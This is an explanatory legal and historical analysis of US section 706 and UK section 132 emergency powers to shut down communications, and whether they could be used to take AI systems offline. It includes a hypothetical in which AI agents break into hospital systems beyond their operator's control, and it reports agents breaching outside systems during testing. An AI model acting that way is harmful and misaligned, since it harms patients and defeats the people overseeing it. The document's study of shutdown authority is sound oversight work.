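# Emergency powers to shut down communications in US and UK law, and whether they could take AI systems offline

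## What the two laws cover and what disconnecting a system means

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 and section 132 of the UK Communications Act 2003 let each country's government order private communications networks closed in an emergency. They are the nearest thing in either country's statutes to a general power to disconnect digital systems.

Section 706, a provision of federal law in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, lets the President close radio stations and wire facilities or put a government department in control of them. The President must first issue a proclamation, which is a formal statement that a war or another qualifying emergency exists. The President can use these powers personally or through the director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, but must issue the proclamation personally.

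Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a Secretary of State (a minister who heads a British government department) order Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a communications provider's right to operate. The minister must have reasonable grounds for believing this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. Ofcom must then give the provider a binding direction, though it has some say over the terms.

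The official heading of section 706, "War powers of President", is accurate for wires, because the President must proclaim a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States before closing a cable facility. War or the threat of war is the trigger, meaning the state of affairs that must exist, or that someone must proclaim or believe to exist, before anyone can use the power. For radio, the triggers also include disasters and other national emergencies. Section 132 does not mention war, and a minister could use it in peacetime.

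Section 706 has separate triggers for radio and cables. A national emergency is enough for a President to use the power over radio, which includes mobile phone networks, but not the power over cables. The cable trigger matters more here because data centres rely mainly on fibre, as Asad Ramzanali told a US Senate committee in his *Written Testimony* (2026). Frederick Joyce, a semi-retired telecommunications lawyer, warned in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* that any President could invoke section 706 whenever there is a purported "national emergency". He had mobile networks in mind, and his warning is right for them but does not hold for cables.

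Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the same 1934 Act, to regulate interstate and foreign communication by wire and radio. Under section 706, the President can suspend the FCC's rules and can close a facility without going through the FCC. In Britain, by contrast, every order passes through Ofcom, so a minister who wants a network closed never deals with the company directly. The 1934 Act is best known for creating the FCC. GBH's *how a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025) described section 706 to a Boston radio audience as a "little-known provision", and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania calls it "little used and largely forgotten".

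Unlike British law, American law also divides communications by medium. The U.S. Code (1994) defines "wire communication" as sending signals of any kind by wire, cable or a similar connection, together with the incidental facilities and services. It defines radio separately, and section 706 sets separate conditions for using the emergency power over it. The British term is "electronic communications network", which section 32 of the Communications Act 2003 defines as a system for conveying signals by electrical, magnetic or electromagnetic energy. The Act's official notes give satellite, mobile and cable television networks and the internet as examples. A fibre cable and a satellite dish at the same building therefore fall under one power in Britain and two in the US.

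Under UK law, an "electronic communications service" is a service that consists mainly of conveying signals over an electronic communications network, such as internet access. A service that supplies or edits the material conveyed is a "content service" and is not included. "Associated facilities" are facilities or services that support a network, a communications service, or other services that run over them. The official notes give electronic programme guides and the conditional access systems used in pay television as examples, which suggests what the drafters had in mind in 2003. Neither country's definitions contain the words "data centre" or "artificial intelligence".

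### The other section 706

Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 shares its number with the emergency power but has nothing to do with emergencies, and nobody can close a network under it. It requires the FCC and state regulators to encourage the spread of broadband. Each year the FCC must assess whether broadband is reaching all Americans quickly enough and, if it isn't, act to speed it up.

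Even specialists mix up the names. The Benton Institute, in *What Section 706 Means for Net Neutrality, Municipal Networks, and Universal Broadband*, calls the broadband provision "Section 706 of the Communications Act", which is the name of the war power. The page is about a 2014 court ruling on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic over other traffic. A reader who took the name literally would wrongly conclude that the judges had ruled on the President's emergency powers.

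Renumbering adds to the confusion. The war power was section 606 of the 1934 Act until Congress renumbered it 706 in 1984. Older documents therefore call it section 606, and lawyers still cite it as 47 U.S.C. 606 because its number in the Code did not change. The broadband provision is 47 U.S.C. 1302, so a Code citation shows which provision a document refers to.

### Why these laws come up in discussions of AI

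Congress wrote section 706 for telegraphs, telephones and radio, and Parliament passed section 132 nearly two decades before AI agents (AI systems that take actions on computers on their own to complete a task) became a concern. The two laws attract interest because nothing better is available. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. He concludes that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running.

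Governments have improvised, as when the US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. It ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The order ended all users' access as a side effect, and it depended on a company that was able and willing to comply.

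In Britain, some politicians complain that ministers have no such power. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, telling the House of Commons in June that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that by September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones was asking the House of Lords for emergency powers over AI systems and data centres, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during testing.

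Sections 706 and 132 are relevant because they apply to domestic networks and can be used quickly. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology from going abroad, and NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article, notes that the British ones would not directly stop a UK company from using UK technology. Under section 706, a President who has issued the right proclamation can close a facility without a vote in Congress. Under section 132, a British provider can object only after Ofcom has given the direction. The same article calls the legal grounds for government shutdown orders "muddled and fragmented", and its own coverage illustrates this, since it discusses export controls and the EU's AI Act but leaves out both section 706 and section 132.

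In a July 2024 memo, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reviewed existing US powers that might be used to oversee advanced AI. It put section 606(c), the radio part of section 706, in a "somewhat less promising" group. But LawAI ranked the powers by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing AI hardware and models. A power could be nearly useless for licensing and still be quite useful in an emergency, so the ranking is weak evidence either way.

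### What an order could reach

Suppose AI agents running in two data centres, one in Virginia and one near London, are breaking into hospital systems, and the company operating the agents cannot stop them. Each data centre has fibre links and a satellite backup. A government could target the links, the companies that carry the traffic, the data centres, or the AI itself.

A link is a physical path for signals, here a fibre cable or a satellite connection. It is the narrowest target and the easiest to get wrong, because the agents need only one path out. An order that shut off the fibre cable but missed the satellite connection would at most slow them down.

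The carrier is the company that runs the link and sells access to it. One site may buy from several carriers, and each carrier has other customers, who in the test case could well include the hospitals under attack. Shutting down a whole carrier to protect a hospital might therefore take that hospital offline. The American power to close applies to stations and facilities, so a President would name the equipment. The British power applies to a provider's entitlement to operate, so a minister has to find the right company, although the direction can be limited to particular networks or services.

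In a policy paper on regulating data centres, the UK government defines a data centre service as a physical structure with a hall for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, plus the supporting power, cooling, security and resilience systems. The firm that owns the building may be neither a carrier nor the operator of the AI, and the same hall may also hold other customers' machines.

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, which processors use to turn an input into an output. By itself it does nothing to a hospital. Perez gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the email. That program is ordinary software, so someone who controls it can stop it by ordinary means, such as revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model produces. This helps a government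 if the operator still has control, but it does not help much in the test case, where the operator has lost it.

Sobel, a British lawmaker, has proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. It would make the same distinction by letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres or, as a separate option, of AI systems in them.

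### What an order could achieve

Orders aimed at these targets can have three results, and "taking a system offline" could mean any of them. An order may stop traffic while everything else carries on, close a facility, or stop computation, so that the processors no longer run the model. The table shows what would happen at the Virginia site if an order worked as intended.

| Target of the order | Traffic | Facility | Computation |
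|---|---|---|---|
| One fibre or satellite link | Stops on that link; the others still carry it | Data centre stays open | Continues |
| A carrier | Stops for all customers on the networks named in the order | Carrier's own stations may close; data centre stays open | Continues |
| The data centre | Stops for every customer in the building | Closes | Stops there, if the machines lose power |
| The AI model and the program running it | Stops for that system only | Data centre stays open | Stops for that system at that site |

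Disconnection belongs in the traffic column because it cuts a system's links to other systems but leaves its computers running. That may be enough for the hospitals, because agents that cannot send signals out of the building cannot break into anything outside it. The agents could still work on whatever they can reach inside, and they could resume what they were doing if anyone restored a link. Disconnection can also shut out the operator's own engineers, who often manage the machines remotely and would have to go there in person.

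If officials close a facility for communications purposes, its links stop working and its staff may leave, but the machines inside keep running until someone shuts them down or they lose power. Cutting the mains would not necessarily stop them, because data centres have backup power.

Even an order that stops computation works only locally. "There's no single plug to pull," as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. In the test case, an order that stopped all the computation in Virginia would leave the agents near London running, under a different government and a different law. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is more optimistic. It describes shutting down AI that is confined to data centres as technically fairly straightforward, and AI that has spread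 to personal computers as much harder to stop. The two accounts are compatible, because turning off a known building is easy, but identifying all the relevant buildings and having authority over them is hard. Identifying them is probably easier for now because, according to the NEPIC article, third-party data centres host nearly all AI systems.

None of these results undoes what the agents have already done. Perez notes that a halted system leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. If the Virginia agents had planted malicious software on a hospital's computers before the order took effect, it would still be running there, because no one had ordered those computers closed.

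## How US presidents gained power over radio and then wires, 1912 to 1951

The earliest version of the power in section 706 was a condition in radio licences. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that federal licences under the Radio Act of 1912 allowed the President to close or seize a station "in time of war or public peril or disaster". The power applied only to radio at first, but it already covered emergencies short of war. The radio part of section 706 still contains the words "public peril or disaster".

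President Woodrow Wilson used the 1912 Act soon after the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. His order of 30 April, quoted on the radio hobby website RF Cafe, was titled "Taking Over Necessary and Closing Unnecessary Radio Stations". It gave the Navy exclusive use of the stations it needed and ordered the rest to close. The law professor David Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, says Wilson nationalised all radio stations under the Navy. The order's title describes what happened more accurately, because it shows that Wilson meant to close some stations and run others.

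### The telephone takeover of 1918

Wilson needed a new law to take over the telephones and telegraphs. On 16 July 1918, Congress passed a joint resolution letting the President take over and operate "any telegraph, telephone, marine cable, or radio system" while the war lasted. Six days later, Wilson proclaimed that he was taking over every telegraph and telephone system in the country from midnight on 31 July, and put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge. He added the marine cables on 2 November, nine days before the armistice. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reprinted the resolution and both proclamations in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), when Congress next considered such a power.

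Customers would have noticed little at first. In his proclamations, Wilson instructed the companies' managers to keep running them as usual until Burleson ordered otherwise, and he allowed the companies to go on paying regular dividends. The resolution was meant to keep the wires working under government control and did not mention closing anything. The 1918 takeover is therefore a precedent for seizing a network, but only a weak one for shutting it down.

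The government paid the companies agreed sums and kept the earnings. It also set the prices, and Burleson's new rates took effect in January 1919, two months after the fighting ended. According to the Purple Motes blog post *government takeover of all telephone systems*, the new rates raised the Bell System's local telephone revenue by about 14 per cent, and Bell received another $9.2 million in compensation.

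South Dakota sued to make the telephone companies charge the lower rates it had set. Its lawyers argued that the war was effectively over and that local telephone prices had nothing to do with winning it. The state's supreme court ruled for South Dakota on a narrower ground, that Congress had left local rates to the states. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Dakota Central Telephone Company et al. v. State of South Dakota* on 2 June 1919, with only Justice Louis Brandeis dissenting.

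Chief Justice Edward White rejected two objections to the takeover itself. The first was that conditions in 1918 had not justified it and that Wilson had acted from improper motives. White replied that this alleged at most a "mere excess or abuse of discretion in exerting a power given", which no court could correct. The second was that Congress had authorised less than complete control. White read the resolution as allowing the President to take everything, including the revenue and the right to set local rates.

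The justices declined to review Wilson's judgement that the takeover was necessary, but Congress had declared war, and had named telephones in the resolution, before he took them over. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law therefore overstates the ruling when it reads it as giving the President vast authority to define "war". A federal court in New York also deferred to the President over the marine cables in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, holding that Congress had put the property at his disposal "without inquiry as to the specific purposes which he might have in mind". Both rulings would help a President whose reasons for an order seemed weak, but they would help less if there were no war, or threat of war, to proclaim.

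### The 1934 Act and the gap it left

The powers in the 1918 resolution lapsed after the peace. Congress put a permanent power over radio into section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. The President could use it in the same broad circumstances as today, including when necessary to preserve American neutrality. He could suspend the FCC's rules for radio stations, close any station and remove its equipment, or hand the station to a government department in return for compensation. Under terms taken from the 1918 resolution, an owner who thought the President's figure too low received 75 per cent of it and could sue for more.

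The 1934 Act's provisions on wires were mostly meant to keep them open. During a war, the President could order any carrier to give priority to messages essential to national defence. The Act also made it a crime to obstruct communications by force or threats in wartime, and the President could use troops to stop anyone who tried. None of this allowed him to close a telephone exchange or a cable station, so when the Japanese navy attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt could order radio stations to shut down but not telephone lines.

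### December 1941

On 10 December, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8964, which passed his section 606 powers to the Defense Communications Board. Broadcasting (1941), the radio industry's weekly magazine, printed the full text. Roosevelt had created the board in September 1940 to plan for a war. James Fly, the chairman of the FCC, also chaired the board, and its other four members came from the Army, the Navy, the State Department and the Treasury.

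Under the order, the board could name particular radio stations, or whole classes of them, for "use, control, supervision, inspection or closure" by the Army, the Navy or another agency. Its only power over wires was to arrange priority for essential messages. Roosevelt also set limits that were not in the statute. The government could take over or close a station only if this was essential to national defence and to the successful conduct of the war, and it had to disrupt industry and civilian morale as little as possible. Owners would keep running their stations as usual unless the board decided otherwise.

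Section 606(c) required a presidential proclamation, but Order 8964 does not cite one. It relies on Congress's declaration of war against Japan and asserts that the section lets the President close stations "under such circumstances". Roosevelt had proclaimed national emergencies in September 1939 and May 1941, and either might have been enough for radio. With the country at war, he apparently saw no need to specify which proclamation he was acting on.

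The order alarmed broadcasters. Fly told them it did not mean "any general taking over" of private radio. But on 11 December, according to Reason's *In a State of Emergency, the President Can Control Your Phone*, Roosevelt told his press secretary, Stephen Early, that the government should take over one of the national broadcasting networks. Early passed this on to Fly as a personal instruction from the President. Fly, whom the article describes as a civil libertarian, had been planning wartime propaganda for more than a year. He argued that Jack Benny, Bob Hope and other radio stars would persuade listeners better than officials on a state-run network, and he eventually won over his colleagues in the administration.

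The following day Fly told Broadcasting that the board and the FCC intended to "keep out of the whole programming field". The remark is consistent with Reason's account of his position, but it doesn't confirm what Early had asked for. If the story is right, one official's objection saved the network, since section 606(c) already gave the President the power to take over its stations.

### Why Congress added wires

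On 18 December the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended a bill to extend the power to wires. House Report 1546 is the best evidence of how Congress understood the bill. The committee was mainly concerned with speed, because the armed forces might need to close or use a line immediately and negotiating a contract takes time. There were several thousand independent telephone companies, besides the telegraph and cable firms, and businesses outside the industry owned thousands of miles of wire. The committee said it did not doubt that the large companies would cooperate, but it did not want the government to have to find and persuade every owner in an emergency.

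The committee also argued that a power over radio alone would not work. Some routes ran partly by radio and partly by wire, and a person cut off from one could often use the other. The committee wrote that to have effective control, a President "cannot exercise powers over one branch of communications and not the other".

The Defense Communications Board supported the bill, and the Secretaries of War, State, the Navy and the Treasury had approved the idea in principle. The committee wanted a power for "particular instances". It said it was not endorsing government ownership, and that no agency planned to take over communications systems in general.

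The bill gave the President, in the committee's words, "in substance the same power" over wires in war or threatened war as he already had over radio. It left out disasters and other national emergencies, which the radio clause covered, and the committee did not explain why. Most likely, everyone involved was thinking about the current war. The committee argued only from military needs, so its report gives little support for extending the wire power to peacetime emergencies.

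The bill became law on 26 January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, with several limits:

- The wire power would end six months after the war or threat of war did.
- Congress could end it sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and which does not go to the President for approval. The committee pointed to the Lend-Lease Act and the First War Powers Act, both of 1941, as precedents.
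- State tax laws and "lawful police regulations" would stay in force, except where they affected government messages or the companies' issues of stocks and bonds.
- Under a subsection that was not in the House committee's version, the President could not rewrite FCC rules in ways that the FCC itself could not. No action under the wire power could have any effect after the power had run out.

All of them are still in the U.S. Code. The clause on state laws was weaker than it looked, because Congress copied it from the 1918 resolution after the Supreme Court had held in Dakota Central that those words did not protect a state's control of telephone rates. The ban on lasting effects matters more for a shutdown, because an order closing a cable station lapses when the power behind it ends. Neither time limit applied to radio, where the President could suspend the rules "for such time as he may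 see fit".

Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9089* (1942) gave the Defense Communications Board the new power on 6 March, in almost the same terms as the radio order. This time he stated that it was necessary to take over certain wire facilities and close others. Again he cited no proclamation, only the war with Japan, Germany and Italy.

### What the government closed

A 2019 Reason article on the danger of a President using the section 606 power treats the Early–Fly exchange as the nearest anyone had come to using it, and states that the power has "never been used". Other writers also say it has never been used. Testing that claim requires knowing who gave each wartime order, because the Army, the FCC and the board all silenced radio stations and only some of their orders depended on section 606.

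On the evening of 8 December, two days before Order 8964, the Army took radio stations off the air in California, Oregon, Washington and Idaho. There was no official explanation, but Broadcasting reported a fear that enemy aircraft would use the transmitters as homing beacons. For the first few hours, stations could carry a one-minute news flash every 15 minutes. Normal service returned after about nineteen and a half hours of complete or partial silence, and more shutdowns followed that week.

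Radio stations around San Francisco had to keep a receiver tuned to KPO, another station in the area. If KPO shut down after an air raid warning, they had to shut down immediately and stay off the air until it came back. Officials were already looking for ways to avoid shutdowns, such as a British technique for making signals useless to navigators. The first shutdown came before the President's order, so it is poor evidence that anyone was using section 606. The Army appears to have acted on its own wartime authority.

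The largest closure was of amateur radio, which had 50,000 stations according to *Broadcasting*. A bulletin of 10 December in *Messages copied from W1AW about WWII* reports that the FCC had ordered the immediate suspension of all amateur operation in the United States and its territories. A governor, mayor or police chief who needed an amateur station for defence could apply in writing to the Defense Communications Board for an exception. The bulletin does not mention the President or section 606. The FCC licensed the amateurs and could withdraw their frequencies, so this nationwide shutdown of private communications looks like an ordinary regulatory order made during an emergency.

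The board's own orders, by contrast, include a plain use of the section 606 power. By early March 1942 the board had made every coastal and marine relay station, which handled messages to and from ships, subject to use, control or closure by the Navy. The text of the order, printed in the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942), a Washington newsletter, cites Executive Order 8964, which rested on section 606. The board's order let the Secretary of the Navy decide which stations to close and which to run, but it does not show how many he closed.

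The FCC's *Tenth Annual Report* (1945) gives better evidence of actual closure. It refers to the "closure provisions" of an order the board made on 25 June 1942, ten days after Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9183* (1942) renamed it the Board of War Communications. In March 1944 the board exempted a radiotelegraph service for farm market news from those provisions, which would have been pointless unless the 1942 order closed services of that kind. By then Roosevelt had delegated to the board his power under section 606 to close radio stations.

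Other wartime changes are harder to classify. The telephone company AT&T reported that radiotelephone circuits to Berlin, Rome and Tokyo stopped when war broke out, but did not say whether anyone had ordered this. In August 1942 the government began operating a CBS listening post for foreign broadcasts in San Francisco. The Heinl Radio Business Letter described this as a takeover, but Fly's account that CBS made the facilities available sounds more like an agreement.

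Ordinary broadcasting continued. In March 1943 the FCC rejected a proposal to suspend AM broadcasting for the war, and in the year to June 1944 the number of standard broadcast stations rose from 912 to 924. Telephone companies stayed in private hands, and traffic on AT&T's long-distance lines grew by a seventh that year. The orders the FCC helped the board prepare in the same period dealt with radio circuits, telegraph priorities and liaison with carriers. None of them closed a wire facility, and the government is not known to have closed one under the 1942 amendment at any other time.

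The government used the power against radio stations in 1942, so the claim that it has "never been used" is wrong. It would be defensible to say that no President has used section 606 to seize a national broadcasting network or is known to have used it to close a wire facility. There is therefore no known example to show how an order to close a data centre's fibre links would work or how a court would treat it.

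### The end of the war and the 1951 amendment

President Harry Truman abolished the Board of War Communications on 24 February 1947 and revoked the orders that had given it powers over radio and wires. On 25 July, almost two years after the fighting stopped, Congress set that day as the official end of the war and of the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 for the purposes of section 606. The wire power therefore expired six months later, in January 1948. Section 606 remained law, and a new proclamation could bring the power back.

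Congress enlarged the radio power again on 24 October 1951, during the Korean War. Until then the President could use it to close a "station for radio communication". The amendment added other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, if they were suitable as a navigational aid at a distance of more than five miles. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the aim was to control equipment that an enemy could use for navigation. West Coast radio stations had gone off the air in 1941 because of the same fear. Congress also made it a crime to wilfully disobey an order under the section.

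Reason mistakenly quotes the 1951 wording as the law in force under Roosevelt in 1941, which makes the wartime power look much broader than it was.

Truman used the amended section within weeks. *Executive Order 10312*, which took effect exactly ten years after Order 8964, called for plans to silence government and private radio stations or control how they operated. Unlike Roosevelt's orders, it cited a proclamation, Truman's declaration of a national emergency in December 1950. The order called only for preparations, so it does not show that he closed any stations.

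Congress built the power up one kind of equipment at a time. Radio in 1912 and navigational devices in 1951 were new technologies, or at least new concerns. Telephones and cables were decades old when Congress acted on them in 1918 and 1942, but war made them seem urgent. In 1941 the House committee called wire and radio "inextricably linked," but it did not suggest that a President could use the radio power over wires. It told Congress that no existing law was enough and asked for an amendment. The U.S. Code lists only one change to the section since 1951, a renumbering in 1984. Congress has never amended it to mention computers or the internet.

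## What section 706 has said since 1951, clause by clause

The 1951 wording was still in force in April 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *War powers of President*. The section has eight subsections, (a) to (h). Subsections (a) and (b) apply only during a war and are mainly meant to keep messages moving. Subsections (c) and (d) contain the shutdown powers, and (e) to (h) cover payment, state law, limits on the President and punishment.

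### Wartime priority and obstruction

Subsection (a) is the wartime priority power from the 1934 Act. During a war, the President may decide which messages carriers must send first, and for how long, on finding this necessary for national defence and security. The President can issue the order directly, or through a chosen person or the FCC. A carrier that obeys is immune from civil and criminal liability for giving those messages priority.

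The priority power in subsection (a) applies only when the country is at war. A threat of war is not enough, and neither is a proclamation, because the subsection does not provide for one. The power also covers only carriers subject to the 1934 Act. Subsections (c) and (d) have no such restriction, so a company that runs a private network for its own use could be outside the priority power but within the power to close.

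The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) training material *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* describes the priority power in subsection (a) as giving the President access to commercial communications in a disaster or other national emergency, but those triggers belong to the radio power in subsection (c). In a peacetime disaster, a President could put a government department in control of a radio station, but could not use subsection (a) to give official calls priority.

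Subsection (b) bans obstructing communications in wartime, but only by physical force or threats of it. Prosecutors would need a different law to charge someone who jammed a network with malicious software. Congress also preserved two provisions of antitrust law that protect trade unions, presumably so that no President could treat a peaceful strike by telephone workers as obstruction.

### Closing radio stations and wire facilities

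Subsections (c) and (d) give the President the same three options: suspend or amend the FCC's rules, close a station and have its equipment removed, or let a government department use or control it. The table compares the conditions as they appear in the U.S. Code.

| | Radio, section 706(c) | Wires, section 706(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States |
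| What the President can close | Any station for radio communication, and certain devices that could serve as navigational aids | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| Duration | Rule changes last as long as the President sees fit; no limit is given for closures | Until six months after the war or threat ends, or an earlier date that Congress sets by concurrent resolution |
| Required finding | The President deems it necessary in the interest of "national security or defense" | The President deems it necessary in the interest of "the national security and defense" |

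The wire and radio clauses even differ on which wars count. For wires, the war or threat of war must involve the United States. The radio clause has no such requirement, so a President could apparently use it during a war between two other countries. Its neutrality trigger assumes such a war, though the wording leaves unclear whether that trigger needs a proclamation. The wire clause also requires a finding about security *and* defence, where the radio clause says *or*. Read literally, this means a President must think that closing a cable station serves both, though it is hard to imagine a war in which that would make a difference.

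The executive branch also reads the radio trigger as broader than the wire trigger. The emergency communications rules of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) appear in the government's online edition of federal regulations as eCFR's *Executive Policy* (1990). They list disasters and national emergencies as grounds for acting on radio, but only war or the threat of war for wires. The rules paraphrase the statute loosely and omit the proclamation it requires for wires, but a regulation cannot remove a condition that Congress put in a statute.

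The radio clause gives the President broader power to change rules than to close equipment. The President can suspend the FCC's rules for any device that emits electromagnetic radiation, which would include a microwave oven. To close a device that isn't a radio station, the President must rely on the 1951 wording on navigational aids, with its limits on frequency and range. That wording excludes both microwave ovens and the lasers in fibre networks, because neither is useful for navigation. The lasers' light also has a frequency of around 200,000 gigahertz, far above the 100-gigahertz limit, so a President could not use the wording to shut down fibre networks.

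Neither subsection specifies how a facility would be closed. The President may "cause the closing" of a facility, which could mean ordering the owner to switch it off or sending officials to do it. Congress did not require notice, a hearing or a written order naming the site. The text still extends the radio power to the Panama Canal Zone, which ceased to exist in 1979.

### "If he deems it necessary"

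Before closing anything under a proclamation, a President must proclaim that the triggering state of affairs exists and deem the action necessary. The President's own opinion is enough to establish necessity.

Section 706 sets no threshold of evidence for the President's finding. By comparison, a claimant in an ordinary civil case must show that a fact is more likely than not, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The President also need not give reasons, consult the FCC or get anyone else to confirm the finding. A British minister using section 132 must at least have reasonable grounds.

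The proclamation requirement is more substantive, because the President must publicly assert a fact. But the powers become available once the President issues the proclamation, and the text does not separately require the fact to be true. Joyce points out in JURIST that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", and that Congress wrote it before politicians began declaring wars on drugs, poverty and terror. The phrase "involving the United States" slightly narrows the condition for using the powers over wire communications, but "threat of war" is also undefined, and the text does not specify who must make the threat.

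A President who closed a station to punish its owner, without believing that national security or defence required it, would still be acting outside the statute. That lack of belief would be very hard to prove, and in Dakota Central the Supreme Court refused to examine Woodrow Wilson's motives for taking over the telephones.

Joyce worries most that a President could use the powers as a threat without closing anything, by warning mobile companies that they risk losing their networks if they carry broadcasters' "negative news". The worry is reasonable, because a President needs a finding of necessity only to act, not to make a threat. The threat would be less credible against a cable company, because carrying it out would require the President to proclaim a war or threat of war. Joyce goes too far in describing the powers as free of any congressional oversight. Congress reserved the right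 to end the wire power by concurrent resolution, although a later Supreme Court ruling makes that check doubtful.

### What counts as wire or radio communication

The scope of the closing powers depends on definitions elsewhere in the Act. A fibre link clearly counts as wire communication, because it is a cable that carries signals. The Act defines radio communication as sending the same kinds of signals by radio.

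The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994) also includes in both terms "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to the transmission, such as the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications. In 1934 this would have covered the telegraph office where a clerk accepted a message and the messenger who delivered it. The obvious modern equivalent is a router, which forwards internet traffic. A mail server that holds messages until someone collects them might also qualify.

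With this addition, a "facility for wire communication" can include a building whose only purpose is to support the transmission. Otherwise, subsection (d) might cover little more than cables and the equipment at each end. The word "incidental" sets the limit. A telephone exchange qualifies because it exists to pass signals along. A bank also has telephone lines, but it uses them for banking, and if that made it a wire facility, almost every building in the country would be one.

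Many buildings fall between the exchange and the bank. Suppose a carrier has its switches on the ground floor of an office block and unrelated companies rent the floors above. The President could close the switching floor, but the text contains no test for whether the power extends to the rest of the building.

Whether a data centre counts as a wire facility depends largely on how broadly the section is read. The narrow reading relies on the wording of subsection (d), which lets the President close a "facility or station" and remove its equipment. This suggests an identifiable piece of communications plant. The definition includes services, but subsection (d) does not list them among the things the President can close, so on this reading the President could shut down a service only by closing the place that provides it. The broad reading relies on the definition, which covers "all" incidental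 facilities and introduces its examples with "among other things". The narrow reading seems better for buildings with some other main purpose, and the broad one for equipment that handles other people's messages.

Congress has updated the Act's definitions more than section 706 itself. The current U.S. Code's *Definitions* open with "advanced communications services", a term that includes internet telephone calls, electronic messaging and video conferencing but does not appear in section 706. Its absence is weak evidence that Congress left those services out, because they travel by wire or radio and the older definitions already cover signals of all kinds.

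### Payment, state law and time limits

Under subsection (e), the President works out the "just compensation" due to owners and certifies the amount to Congress, which has to appropriate the money. If the President certifies $10 million for the use of an exchange and the owner rejects the figure, they receive $7.5 million and can sue for the rest. If the court then values the use at $12 million, the government owes another $4.5 million.

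All of this applies to "use or control" by a government department. Neither (c) nor (d) plainly promises payment for closing a facility or removing its equipment, and (e) refers only to "such use or control". If the Army ran an exchange for a month, the owner would have a clear claim under section 706, but if the President shut it for the same month, the owner might have none, despite losing just as much business. Closing a network could therefore cost the government less than running it. The owner could argue that shutting a facility is a way of controlling it, but Congress listed closing and control as separate options. If that argument failed, the owner would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and persuade a court that a temporary shutdown was a taking.

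Subsection (f) is the clause on state laws that Congress copied from 1918. Its "lawful police regulations" are ordinary rules on matters such as health and safety. A state could still tax a closed exchange and enforce its fire code there. It probably could not order the exchange to reopen, because the clause protects the states' existing powers but does not let them override the President's.

Under subsection (g), the President can amend the FCC's rules only in ways that the FCC itself could. The FCC has no power to censor broadcasts, for example, so a President could not use section 706 to write a censorship rule. The limit covers only amendments, so the President could still close a station.

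Closures under the wire power end when that power lapses, but the text sets no time limit on the closure of a radio station. A station owner could reasonably argue that a closure should end when the emergency that prompted it ends, but would have to rely on the clause's purpose rather than its wording.

### Penalties

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under section 706 faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine in the text for a company is $5,000. The maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years for someone who means to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. Subsection (h) also covers a person who wilfully "causes or suffers" a failure to obey, so an executive who told engineers to ignore an order could go to prison.

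The $5,000 figure is almost certainly out of date. Under the general federal fine statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, a court can impose the fine in a particular law or a general maximum, whichever is higher, unless that law expressly opts out, and subsection (h) does not. An offence punishable by up to a year in prison is a Class A misdemeanour, for which the general maximum is $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation. The court can exceed those amounts by imposing a fine of up to twice what the offender gained or the victims lost. Federal law puts an offence in the same class whoever commits it, which counts against an argument a company might make that it belongs in a lower class, with a $10,000 limit, because it cannot be imprisoned.

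For a large carrier, $200,000 is still a small sum, and subsection (h) does not add a fine for each day a company disobeys. The threat of prison would probably matter more to the people deciding whether to comply.

### Who can give the order

Section 2.3 of Executive Order 13618, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy*, delegates the President's powers under subsections (a), (c), (d) and (e) to the director of OSTP. The delegation takes effect only if the President has done what the statute requires, "including issuing any necessary proclamations and findings". The finding that action is necessary is presumably one of these. The President would therefore proclaim the emergency and make the finding, and the director could then pick the stations, order the closures and work out the compensation. The President keeps the power to use troops under subsection (b).

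In Executive Order 13618, *Assignment of National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications Functions* (2012), President Barack Obama asked his homeland security adviser and the OSTP director only to make recommendations about the section 706 powers and to monitor their use. He also revoked a 1984 order that had delegated those powers. President Donald Trump restored the delegation in December 2020, adding it to Executive Order 13618 through section 6 of Executive Order 13961.

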